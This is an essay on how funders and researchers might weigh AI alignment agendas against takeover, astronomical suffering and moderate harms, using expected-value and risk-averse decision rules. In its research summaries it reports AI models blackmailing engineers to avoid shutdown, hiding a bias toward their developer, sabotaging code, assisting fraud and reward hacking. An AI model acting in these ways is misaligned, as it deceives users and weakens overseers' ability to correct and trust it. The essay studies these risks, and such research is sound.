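# How attitudes toward risk should shape the choice among alignment research agendas

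## The choice and the people who face it

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, or to limit the damage if they do not. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that also funds research, describes the aim in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. The harms that researchers hope to prevent differ enormously in size and likelihood. Some researchers work to stop AI from killing everyone, some to prevent suffering on an unprecedented scale, and some to stop the deception and bad advice that chatbots already produce. Money and working years spent on one of these aims are not available for the others, so somebody has to choose among them, and that choice depends largely on how to treat small chances of very large harms.

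Suppose a foundation has ten million pounds to spend and three proposals to choose from, each of which could use all the money. The first team wants to build an AI that has no goals of its own, as a defence against AI takeover. The second wants to find out what makes a model cruel or vengeful. The third wants to catch models that give users slanted advice. A young machine-learning researcher with an offer from each team has the same options, but cannot split a career among them as easily as the foundation can split its budget.

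Real funders and researchers face versions of this choice. UK AISI's grant programme, the Alignment Project, drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Its staff assessed relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. These criteria are sensible, but they don't determine how to weigh a slim chance of preventing extinction against a good chance of preventing something milder. Researchers face the choice when deciding where to work. In an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged researchers at the leading AI companies to leave, while granting that staying gives them far more information and resources than outsiders have.

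They choose among alignment agendas. An agenda is a research programme made up of a goal and the questions its supporters think they must answer to reach it. For example, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets the goals of stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and of designing systems that don't attempt them. It then breaks these goals into questions for each discipline, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical.

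### Work against takeover and extinction

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. This kind of alignment work addresses extinction through takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot win back. Humans might survive a takeover, but it makes sense to group permanent loss of control with extinction because either would end humanity's ability to decide its own future.

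Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, aims to prevent AI takeover through an agenda called Scientist AI. Today's models learn first by imitating human text and then from rewards for answers that users approve of. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that both steps can produce goals nobody asked for, copied from human drives or learned in the pursuit of approval. LawZero instead proposes a system that only estimates the probability of events. Its training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the system can learn to explain human opinions without adopting them. Training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers on the world, which removes the incentive to manipulate anyone. Separate, auditable code handles any actions, and a guardrail withholds answers that it rates as too risky.

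*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team under Bengio, gives the formal argument. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and the training objective penalises the miscalibration that such dishonesty involves. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance of training a dangerous predictor is therefore extremely small. LawZero acknowledges that the argument covers hidden goals in the predictor but not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of larger agents that someone might build on top of it.

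Other work starts from the models that companies already sell. In earlier tests with fictional scenarios, models from several companies blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts by the AI company Anthropic to train such behaviour away. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misconduct on one such test to about zero. Training it directly on cases resembling the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits, which is a reason not to trust the score.

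### Work against astronomical suffering

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, large compared with all other expected suffering. This comparison excludes most catastrophes, including many terrible ones. A risk can meet the definition whether or not anyone can do much about it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British charity, exists to reduce s-risks and has two main agendas. One concerns "personas", which CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda* loosely defines as collections of correlated propensities in a language model. The traits of interest are sadism, spitefulness and punitiveness. An AI indifferent to people might destroy everything of value, but CLR argues that a powerful AI that wants to cause harm could do significantly worse. CLR reported in its *Summer Update 2026* that it was narrowing this work to malevolent personas.

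CLR's other agenda is about conflict between AI systems. Suppose two AIs are bargaining over a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in these incompatible demands before either finds out. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* studies changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with. In one of its examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor system, and incompatible demands would lead one of them to set off a doomsday device. If both had added a clause to renegotiate in the event of conflict, they could have fallen back on attempting takeover without the device. That would still be dreadful for everyone else, so the aim is modest. The clause makes failure less destructive without making agreement more likely.

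### Work on moderate harms

Moderate harm is serious and lasting damage from AI that leaves humanity alive and its future still worth having. The term "moderate" is relative to the other two classes, and such harm can include a great deal of misery.

AI models can deceive their users. In *Value Leakage*, a paper listed on Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues posed as a user considering an investment in an AI company and asked Claude Opus 4.8 how likely the AI bubble was to pop. It gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly didn't disclose this influence on its answer. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) present case studies of leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while acting as autonomous agents. According to *Normative Conflicts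 and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), chatbots marketed as companions are more likely to influence what their users believe and do.

One slanted answer about a share price is a nuisance. The same slant does moderate harm only when it reaches a great many users over years, and a funder of this work is betting that small failures add up in that way.

### One project, several aims

The same project can be worth funding for more than one of the three aims. The best evidence comes from a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. In a *Nature* paper that also appears on Center on Long-Term Risk's list, Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and claimed that AI should enslave humans, with misaligned responses in as many as half of cases. Funders worried about bad advice, takeover or cruelty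 all have reason to support research on this.

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and elsewhere then developed a partial remedy called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then drop it afterwards. In a toy example, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capitals. A model trained with an instruction to speak Spanish learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. This probably works because the instruction makes the trait unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. CLR came to this work through its concern with s-risks. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that Anthropic found the technique effective against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. CLR's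 *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both extinction risk and s-risk.

Conflict research covers a similar range. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) treats conflict as one of three ways groups of AI systems can fail, along with miscoordination and collusion. Its concerns extend well beyond s-risks to safety, governance and ethics. LawZero traces seemingly harmless flattery and resistance to shutdown to the same training pressure.

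Still, the overlap is partial. An indifferent AI could kill everyone without causing astronomical suffering, and a cruel one might keep its victims alive. Progress on alignment could even raise some s-risks through a near miss, in which an AI's goals are almost the intended ones but contain an error that makes the result worse than a complete failure. So a funder cannot assume that money spent against one harm also reduces the risk of the others.

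### Probability, utility and expected value

To compare proposals, a funder needs a way to combine the probability of each outcome with its utility, a number for how good the outcome would be if it happened. The expected value of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

A simple case comes from Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a report by a research organisation that advises on charitable spending. One button saves 10 people with 99% certainty. The other has a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people and otherwise saves nobody. If utility is simply the number of lives saved, then:

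- the safe option has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives;
- the gamble has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,200 = 12 lives.

The gamble has the higher expected value, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Rethink Priorities then asks whether someone who accepts this would be equally comfortable with a one in 100 billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion lives, which also has an expected value of 12. Work against extinction or s-risks tends to resemble the gamble, while work on deployed models tends to resemble the safe option. The comparison is rough because nobody knows the probabilities in alignment research nearly this precisely.

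Three families of decision rules treat such numbers differently. Expected-value maximisation ranks options by the average of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Risk-weighted rules, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, also use an average, but give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. Worst-case rules ignore the probabilities and compare only each option's worst possible outcome.

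In the example, a cautious chooser might count the gamble's 1% chance of success as 0.5% and the safe option's 99% as 98% (these weights are invented). The gamble would then score 6 lives and the safe option 9.8, which reverses their ranking. The simplest worst-case rule ranks the two equally, because either button could save nobody.

### Values, beliefs and attitudes to risk

People may press the safe button for quite different reasons. Their values could lead them to it. Someone who thinks saving 1,200 people is only 90 times as good as saving 10, rather than 120 times, will find the gamble worse in expected value, because it breaks even at 99 times. Their beliefs could also lead them to it. Someone who puts the gamble's chance of success at 0.8% will expect it to save 9.6 lives, slightly fewer than the safe button's 9.9. Or the reason could be their attitude to risk. Someone might accept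 the 1% chance, count every life equally, and still refuse to give up ten nearly certain rescues for a long shot.

These are easy to confuse, partly because economists often use "risk aversion" to mean that utility levels off as the amounts grow, and in this example that levelling off is a fact about values. A special concern with risk also doesn't always favour the safe button. Rethink Priorities reduces the gamble to 900 lives, which lowers its expected value to 9, and points out that someone might still choose it because avoiding 900 deaths seems especially important.

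Support for an agenda can rest on the same three grounds. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) starts from the value judgement, stated in its *About us*, that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh suffering, especially extreme suffering. Anyone who agrees will assign s-risks a very low utility, and can then rank CLR's work first by expected value alone, without any risk aversion. A second donor might weigh happiness and suffering equally but think that destructive conflict between AIs is likely. A third might share neither view and give because the worst outcomes deserve more weight than their probabilities. All three support the same work, but they would respond to different arguments. A convincing forecast that AI systems will bargain peacefully should weaken the second donor's reason for giving. The other two may give as before if the remaining chance of conflict is still large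 enough, given their values or weights.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also combines a belief with a value in its case for its bargaining work. It agrees that advanced AIs will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without help, but argues that the stakes are so large that the remaining chance of a mistake justifies the effort. This is an expected-value argument, because it multiplies the chance of a mistake by the value of what is at stake.

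Some public statements are harder to classify. In the letter to AI researchers, Bengio writes that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Read literally, this expresses the strictest attitude to risk, which rejects any chance of catastrophe, however small. But that would rule out LawZero's own design, because its safety case is only that the chance of disaster is very small under certain assumptions, and it explicitly stops short of a guarantee. A more charitable reading is that Bengio believes the present danger is high, and cites the recent loss of control over AI agents as evidence. A researcher deciding whether to follow the letter's advice would need to know which reading is right, because new evidence about the danger could change that belief but not a refusal to accept any risk.

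## Writing down what each agenda changes

A decision rule can rank alignment agendas only after someone has written down what each agenda would change. A funder first lists the ways the future might go and gives each a utility and a probability, assuming the money is not spent. For each agenda, the funder then states how much probability the work would move, and from which outcome to which. People tend to leave out which outcomes gain probability. For example, "This team reduces the risk of extinction" doesn't specify which of the outcomes where humanity survives would become more likely.

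### A worked example

The foundation has ten million pounds and three teams to choose from. The numbers below are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and they are not evidence that ten million pounds would reduce extinction risk by a whole percentage point.

| Outcome | Utility | No new work | Takeover prevention | Suffering prevention | Moderate-harm reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
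| Flourishing future | 100 | 50% | 50.556% | 50% | 51.5% |
| Damaged future | 60 | 39% | 39.433% | 39% | 37.5% |
| Extinction | 0 | 10% | 9% | 10.2% | 10% |
| Astronomical suffering | −100 | 1% | 1.011% | 0.8% | 1% |

The "no new work" column is the foundation's forecast if it funds none of the teams. The forecast still includes alignment research, since other funders and the AI companies will continue their work.

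Only the gaps between utilities matter, so extinction is set at 0 for convenience. Moving from extinction to the damaged future (a gap of 60) is worth one and a half times as much as moving from the damaged future to the flourishing one (a gap of 40). Astronomical suffering, at −100, is as far below extinction as flourishing is above it, so someone who maximises expected value would be indifferent between certain extinction and a coin toss between flourishing and astronomical suffering. Many people would refuse that coin toss, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's view that happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering suggests a value much lower than −100.

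The outcomes also have to cover every possible future without overlapping, which is harder than it looks. Suppose people settle thousands of planets, each with about as much misery as Earth has today. The total suffering would be astronomical, yet most of the inhabitants might be glad to be alive. The last row in the example is only for futures worse than no future at all, so this future counts as damaged or flourishing. Worlds in which AI has taken permanent control but some humans survive are grouped with extinction, although life in them could be anything from comfortable to dreadful.

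Takeover prevention cuts extinction from 10% to 9%. The example divides that percentage point among the other three outcomes in proportion to their existing probabilities, which add up to 90%. Flourishing gains 50/90 of a point, the damaged future 39/90, and astronomical suffering 1/90, or 0.011 points. This assumes that a world saved from extinction has the same prospects as any other world that survives. That may be too optimistic, because a world that only just escapes takeover could have badly controlled AI and frightened governments, in which case more of the point belongs in the damaged row.

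Suffering prevention moves 0.2 points of probability from astronomical suffering to extinction, because this kind of work often makes a failure less terrible without preventing it. An example is the clause that lets two bargaining AIs fall back from a doomsday device to an ordinary takeover attempt. Moderate-harm reduction moves 1.5 points from the damaged future to the flourishing one and doesn't change the probabilities of the two worst outcomes.

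### Survival also preserves bad futures

A funder who looked only at the extinction row would conclude that the suffering-prevention team does harm, because its work raises the probability of extinction to 10.2%. A funder who looked only at the bottom row would conclude the same about takeover prevention, because preventing extinction leaves open the possibility that humanity survives and has a horrible future.

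How much this matters depends on the utilities. When takeover prevention moves a point out of extinction, the benefit is proportional to the average utility of the futures that the point moves into:

(50 × 100 + 39 × 60 + 1 × u) / 90

Here u is the utility of astronomical suffering. When u is −100, the average is about 80, so survival is well worth having. The average falls to zero when u reaches −7,340. Someone who maximises expected value and sets u at −10,000 should therefore think that preventing takeover makes things worse, even though it raises the chance of astronomical suffering by only about one in 9,000.

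That result depends heavily on the proportional spread. A takeover could lead to astronomical suffering, for instance if the winning AI is cruel, and then preventing takeover might lower the number in the bottom row instead of raising it. The person with −10,000 would then switch from opposing the team to supporting it. So it's worth settling whether the team's work raises or lowers that small number before arguing about how large it is.

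### Near misses

Work on alignment might also raise the chance of suffering more directly. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, set out the argument from near misses, in which an AI ends up with almost human goals. Such an AI would care about minds, so its mistakes may cause them to suffer. An AI with goals unrelated to human ones, such as making as many paperclips as possible, may well kill everyone, but it has no particular reason to fill space with creatures that can feel.

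In Tomasik's first example, engineers give an AI a perfect account of human values, but an error reverses its sign, so the AI sets out to minimise everything people value. In his second, they ask for a universe full of happy creatures, but the AI has a slightly wrong idea of happiness and creates vast numbers of minds with something like chronic depression. The second example seems a little more realistic, but the first would be much worse because the AI would be trying to cause suffering rather than causing it by mistake.

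If this is right, near-miss risk rises and then falls as alignment research progresses. The risk is about zero with no research, because AI goals land nowhere near human ones, and it is zero again with perfect research. Another year of work lowers it only if the field is already past the peak. Even a tiny chance of a near miss could matter to someone who cares mainly about suffering. In a deliberately crude calculation, Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. A sign error that produced the maximum would then account for more expected suffering than the default if its probability were above one in a million.

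A common reply is that nobody hits such a target by accident. Descriptions of paradise and hell precise enough for an AI to act on would be enormously long, and about equally long, so engineers whose tools are too crude to specify paradise couldn't specify hell either. They would end up with an AI whose goals are more or less arbitrary, and it would kill people without tormenting them. On this view, only a very narrow range of technical skill produces hell.

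The reply works well against the idea of producing hell by chance, but less well against the sign error, because there the engineers have already written the long description and one wrong bit reverses it. Something similar has happened on a small scale. While OpenAI researchers were training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write the kind of text that people had rated worst. The researchers found the problem when the run finished. That error was easy to spot and correct, but a near miss on Tomasik's scale would need an error that survives testing in a system nobody can switch off.

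Another reply is that near misses are possible, but more alignment research doesn't make them more likely. A near miss is an AI with goals close enough to what people want to avoid extinction, but different enough to produce a hellish outcome. Today's models learn from human writing and pick up human concepts, including suffering, whether or not anyone funds alignment. They are therefore already close enough for near misses to be possible, and more alignment research should mostly bring them closer to what people want. The research would be dangerous if current methods produced AI with goals so far from human ones that it caused extinction, because better alignment could then lead to a near miss instead.

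This is the more convincing reply for the models that companies now build. Emergent misalignment is consistent with it, since models that turn malicious after training on insecure code seem to have already learned the concept of a villain. It also suggests that a fairly small error in training can push a model towards bad values. More precise alignment isn't a complete answer, though. A hostile rival could threaten people to gain leverage over an AI that cares about them, and a sadistic or authoritarian group could use good alignment tools to get exactly what it wants. Some people who dismiss the risk of AI causing extreme suffering by accident take the risk of deliberate harm quite seriously.

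In the running example, about 1% of the probability that takeover prevention saves goes to astronomical suffering. To cancel the benefit in expected value, near misses would have to raise that share to about 45%, with the rest split between flourishing and damaged futures as before. That is far more than the near-miss argument supports. For the person who puts astronomical suffering at −10,000, however, the threshold is about 0.8%, so the dispute over near misses matters a lot to the decision. Such a person still has better options than opposing alignment research. Tomasik, who has no firm view on whether near-miss AIs would cause more suffering than other AIs, suggests research specifically on avoiding near misses.

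### Safety work that raises the stakes of failure

A different worry is that safety work lets AI systems grow more powerful before they fail. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue this using the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling, so if someone gives it to her, she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

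The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. The authors suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have at that first failure.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make matters worse.

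It seems to follow that we shouldn't do AI safety work at all. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to say which premise is false.

An optimist would reject the first premise and say that safety can improve faster than danger grows. The paper argues in reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that control gets disproportionately harder to improve as it nears perfection, while destruction needs no precision. Even if AI's power to protect and its power to harm grew at the same rate, a temporary lapse in protection would eventually let harm get ahead, and a later lapse would do more damage.

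The first premise is nevertheless the weakest. Suppose that without safety work a failure is certain and does 10 units of damage, while with it a failure would do 15 units but has only a 50% chance of ever happening (invented numbers again). The expected damage falls from 10 to 7.5, so the safety work is worth doing even though it makes the failure worse. One possible reply is that on a long enough timeline the 50% becomes 100%. That is true if the yearly risk stays above some fixed positive level. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of a failure ever happening stays below 20%. The difficulties the paper lists are reasons to doubt that safety can improve so fast, but they fall well short of showing that it can't.

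The comparison with climbing also relies on an unstated assumption that the first fall prevents later ones. A climber who breaks her leg at four feet stops climbing, but an AI company whose product fails will probably fix it and carry on, so a world that withholds safety work may get both the small failure and the large one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. They accept that you should obviously save it, even though the first attack will then be a bigger one. But they reply that the AI case is less clear-cut, because a small disaster might make later ones less likely.

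That possibility is the part of the argument a funder should keep. In the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters expected warning events to bring in protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, quietly removing the small failures could also remove the warnings that prompt those rules. In the running example, moderate-harm reduction moves 1.5 points across a gap of 40. Moving one point from the damaged future to extinction, a gap of 60, would cancel that benefit. A team that catches slanted advice and publishes its findings runs less of this risk than one that patches the models silently, because publishing still warns people about the failure.

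The argument also applies to some agendas more than others. Training that makes a model well behaved enough to sell resembles the climber's chalk, which makes a fall less likely. The clause that keeps two AIs from setting off a doomsday device is more like a mat at the foot of the cliff, which makes a fall less harmful. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that measures of the second kind will do much against the worst failures. They add that such measures may sometimes delay a failure and sometimes hasten it, and that a delayed failure does more harm because the AI is more powerful by then. But they allow that some measures do both jobs, like handles fixed to the rock that make a fall less likely and also give a falling climber something to grab.

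### Published estimates of extinction risk

The example's 10% for extinction falls within the range of published estimates, but the range is so wide that this is only weak support for the figure. The estimates are also answers to different questions, which are easy to confuse.

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group. It contacted around 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. One version of the question asked about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high numbers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports medians of 5% or 10% for every version. In response to the concern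 that worried researchers were more likely to reply, it reports that those who had thought about the subject little or hardly at all also gave a median of 5%. This is some evidence against that bias, but it also means that some answers came from people who had given the subject little thought.

The result can vary greatly depending on who answers. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the same question beforehand, and the mean answer was 50.5%. They acknowledge that people who choose to attend such an event are not a random sample.

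Surveys of researchers' worries or policy preferences don't provide a probability of extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and found that 3% named existential risk as their main worry. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Both results are compatible with a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction. A researcher who gives that estimate could still worry more about something likelier, or could want a halt.

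Forecasting panels answer narrower questions. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel of AI experts on the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert put this at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the median estimates rise to 5% and 10%. The institute's later post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), reports the experts' forecast without assuming either scenario: 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

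These estimates are for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, not for extinction. In an older tournament, AI experts gave a median of 12% for a catastrophe of this size by 2100 and 3% for extinction. Superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, gave about 2% and 0.4%. If the ratio between the experts' two figures still held, the panel's 10% for a world of rapid progress would imply an extinction risk of 2 or 3%.

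*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets a still lower bar for catastrophe. It counts a harm as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. The study surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. With business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level, and the highest, AI with dangerous capabilities, got 21.5%. Much of this harm belongs in the example's damaged future, and a future with a $100 billion loss might still flourish.

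The wording of individual forecasts changes quickly as others repeat them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's post on automated forecasts restates this as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. Shendruk (2026), though a sceptic, makes a similar mistake in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. The piece quotes Anthropic's head of alignment science as putting the risk above 10% "within the next decade", then restates it as a risk by 2030, less than half that time.

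Careful people who have looked at the same arguments still disagree by orders of magnitude. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. We can't yet tell from track records who is right. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* treats it as an open question whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term existential risk.

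### Published estimates of s-risk

Almost no comparable estimates exist for s-risks. The surveys and panels above give no separate figure for astronomical suffering. AI Impacts asked its respondents about "extremely bad" outcomes but gave human extinction as the example, so its total doesn't show how many had astronomical suffering in mind. Saeri and colleagues asked about risks to the welfare of AI systems, which is relevant because many of the beings who suffer in an s-risk could be digital. But their scale for rating harm had no category for harm to an AI, so experts had to adapt the column for human and civil rights, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question.

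Most of the other numbers people cite are assumptions. Tomasik's one in a million is a threshold in a thought experiment, and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew stipulates the probabilities in his model of the choice between extinction and misery. People who think accidental hells require a very precise error would choose a probability far below the example's 1%, while those who fear that cruel people will control aligned AI might choose one above it. A funder who works on s-risks still has to choose a figure, and it will probably depend more on how they think AI will go wrong than on any data.

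### Common errors

The most common mistake is probably double counting. Saeri and colleagues point out that their categories overlap. An AI that helps somebody make a bioweapon, for example, could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. Adding up eighteen risks with at least a 10% chance each would give at least 180%, which can't be the chance of a catastrophe. Benefits can be double counted too. If research on emergent misalignment helps against both takeover and cruelty, a funder who credits its full effect to two agendas counts it twice. An agenda also shouldn't get credit for a discovery that an AI company would have made the same year without the grant.

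A subtler mistake is to record which outcome an agenda makes less likely without recording which outcome becomes more likely instead. Suppose the foundation notes that suffering prevention "cuts s-risk by 0.2 points" and tacitly assumes that those worlds flourish instead. It would then overstate the agenda's value by a factor of two, because it would use a utility gap of 200 when the real gap, from astronomical suffering to extinction, is 100.

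The estimated gain also depends on the baseline risk. In the example, takeover prevention removes a tenth of a 10% extinction risk, which is a gain of one percentage point. If the risk were really 3%, removing a tenth of it would gain only 0.3 points. A funder who lowers the baseline to 3% but leaves the gain at one point implicitly assumes that the team removes a third of the risk instead of a tenth.

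Another problem is the habit of treating a guess as a measurement. Shendruk objects that a percentage lends scientific authority to a claim with no data behind it. Saeri and colleagues similarly describe their own results as summaries of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies. AI Impacts agrees that its forecasts are rough, but replies that policymakers bet on guesses about the future whether or not they write them down. Both points seem right. Writing a guess down lets other people see it and argue with it, but the guess becomes harmful when the foundation forgets where it came from.

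The estimate that matters most to a funder is how much a particular agenda would change the likelihood of disaster, and it has the least evidence behind it. Surveys cover the likelihood itself but hardly ever an agenda's effect on it. The closest evidence in these sources is a second scenario in the study of 24 risks, in which governments and companies adopt pragmatic safeguards. In that scenario, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe drops from 18 to five. But that is the combined effect of many safeguards across society, and it doesn't show what one team would achieve with ten million pounds. The foundation has to estimate that itself, and it would be sensible to try several values and check whether its preferred agenda still comes out best.

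## Deciding what the risk attitude applies to

A funder who claims to be risk-averse has not said what the risk aversion applies to. "Risk-averse" can mean at least three things, which can lead to opposite choices of grants.

Outcome risk aversion is extra concern to avoid bad states of the world, whoever causes or prevents them. Difference-making risk aversion is extra concern that one's own action might achieve nothing or do harm. Ambiguity aversion is reluctance to rely on options whose probabilities are uncertain. The usual illustration is a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather draw from the first urn, whichever colour wins the bet.

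A grant with a one in a thousand chance of preventing extinction appeals to a funder with outcome risk aversion, because it acts on one of the worst things that could happen. It appeals less to a funder with difference-making risk aversion, because the money has a 999 in 1,000 chance of achieving nothing. An ambiguity-averse funder is wary of it because estimates like "one in a thousand" are usually guesses.

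The "difference" here is how much better the world is than it would have been if the funder had done nothing, which can be less than the good the funder personally did. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) describe two passers-by who see a child drowning in a pond with room for only one rescuer. The less able one jumps in quickly to be the one who saves the child. She may well succeed, but the child would have been safer if she had left the rescue to the other. A researcher who takes a job that a slightly better candidate would have filled is in much the same position.

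### When caution favours the long shot

*How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) tests the common assumption that a cautious donor should prefer the sure thing, using three programmes of equal expected value. Without them, the world might see a terrible event (utility −100), a wonderful event (100) or neither (0). A steady programme adds about one unit of utility if neither event happens. "Existential insurance" cuts the probability of the terrible event by one percentage point, and an "existential lottery ticket" raises the probability of the wonderful event by one point.

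A donor with outcome risk aversion ranks the insurance first, the steady programme second and the lottery ticket last. A donor who likes risk reverses that order, so neither puts the steady programme first. An ambiguity-averse donor would put it first if nobody knows exactly how far the other two programmes would shift the probabilities. A preference for safe, proven work must therefore rest on ambiguity aversion or on a concern with the difference one makes, at least when expected values are equal.

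A funder who is averse to ambiguity must still decide whether that aversion applies to what a grant will do or to how the future will go. Greaves and colleagues point out that the level of extinction risk is already extremely ambiguous, and that there is no particular reason to think that work to reduce it adds to the ambiguity. The complaint that such work rests on guesses is therefore about ambiguity in the difference the work makes, rather than in how the future will go.

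### Duffy's comparison of nine projects

Laura Duffy's 2023 study for Rethink Priorities, the source of the two-button case, estimates how much these distinctions matter. It compares nine ways to spend $1,000:

- In global health, the options are bed nets from the Against Malaria Foundation and lobbying for road-safety laws in developing countries.
- For farmed animals, they are campaigns against cages for hens, stunning shrimp before slaughter, and a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in shrimp farms.
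- The other four reduce the risk of existential and lesser catastrophes. "Risky" projects are less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire than "conservative" ones, but their expected effect is larger. Duffy models each kind twice, with effects that last 100 to 1,000 years ("near-term") or 10,000 to 100,000 years ("long-term"), holding each range with 90% confidence.

Duffy models outcome risk aversion with risk-weighted expected utility, Buchak's rule that gives worse outcomes extra weight. The model covers eight states of the world, one for each combination of whether hens are suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether a catastrophe destroys the value of the future.

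Three models cover difference-making. In two of them, a project gets credit only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Duffy built one of these with a colleague, Hayley Clatterbuck, by applying Buchak's rule to the difference made. The other, weighted linear utility, penalises harms in proportion to their size. In the third model, a project gets credit just for lowering the probability of a catastrophe, and ambiguity aversion is applied to the uncertainty about the size of that reduction.

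The scores are orders of magnitude. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of risk-weighted value per $1,000, and −3 means a loss at least that large, so the donor would do better to keep the money. A score of 0 means a value between −10 and 10 units. The difference-making column below uses the model that Duffy built with Clatterbuck, and the last column uses the model that gives weight to lower probabilities.

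| Project | Expected value | Moderate outcome risk aversion | Moderate difference-making risk aversion | Higher ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risky | 5 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Long-term conservative | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Near-term risky | 3 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Near-term conservative | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Shrimp, ammonia | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Shrimp, stunning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
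| Bed nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The long-term risky project ranks first by expected value and under outcome risk aversion, but last under moderate difference-making risk aversion. Because the units differ between columns, it is safer to compare the order within each column and whether a score is above or below zero. The project's drop from 5 to 4, for example, doesn't mean it lost nine-tenths of its value. Road-safety lobbying, which the table omits, is about as good as bed nets by expected value. It has roughly a 24% chance of success, and low to moderate difference-making risk aversion cuts its relative value by at least half.

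In the last column, the risky catastrophe projects fall far below zero, while the conservative ones keep their scores. So even an ambiguity-averse funder can support work to prevent extinction, provided that lowering its probability counts as making a difference and the work is unlikely to backfire.

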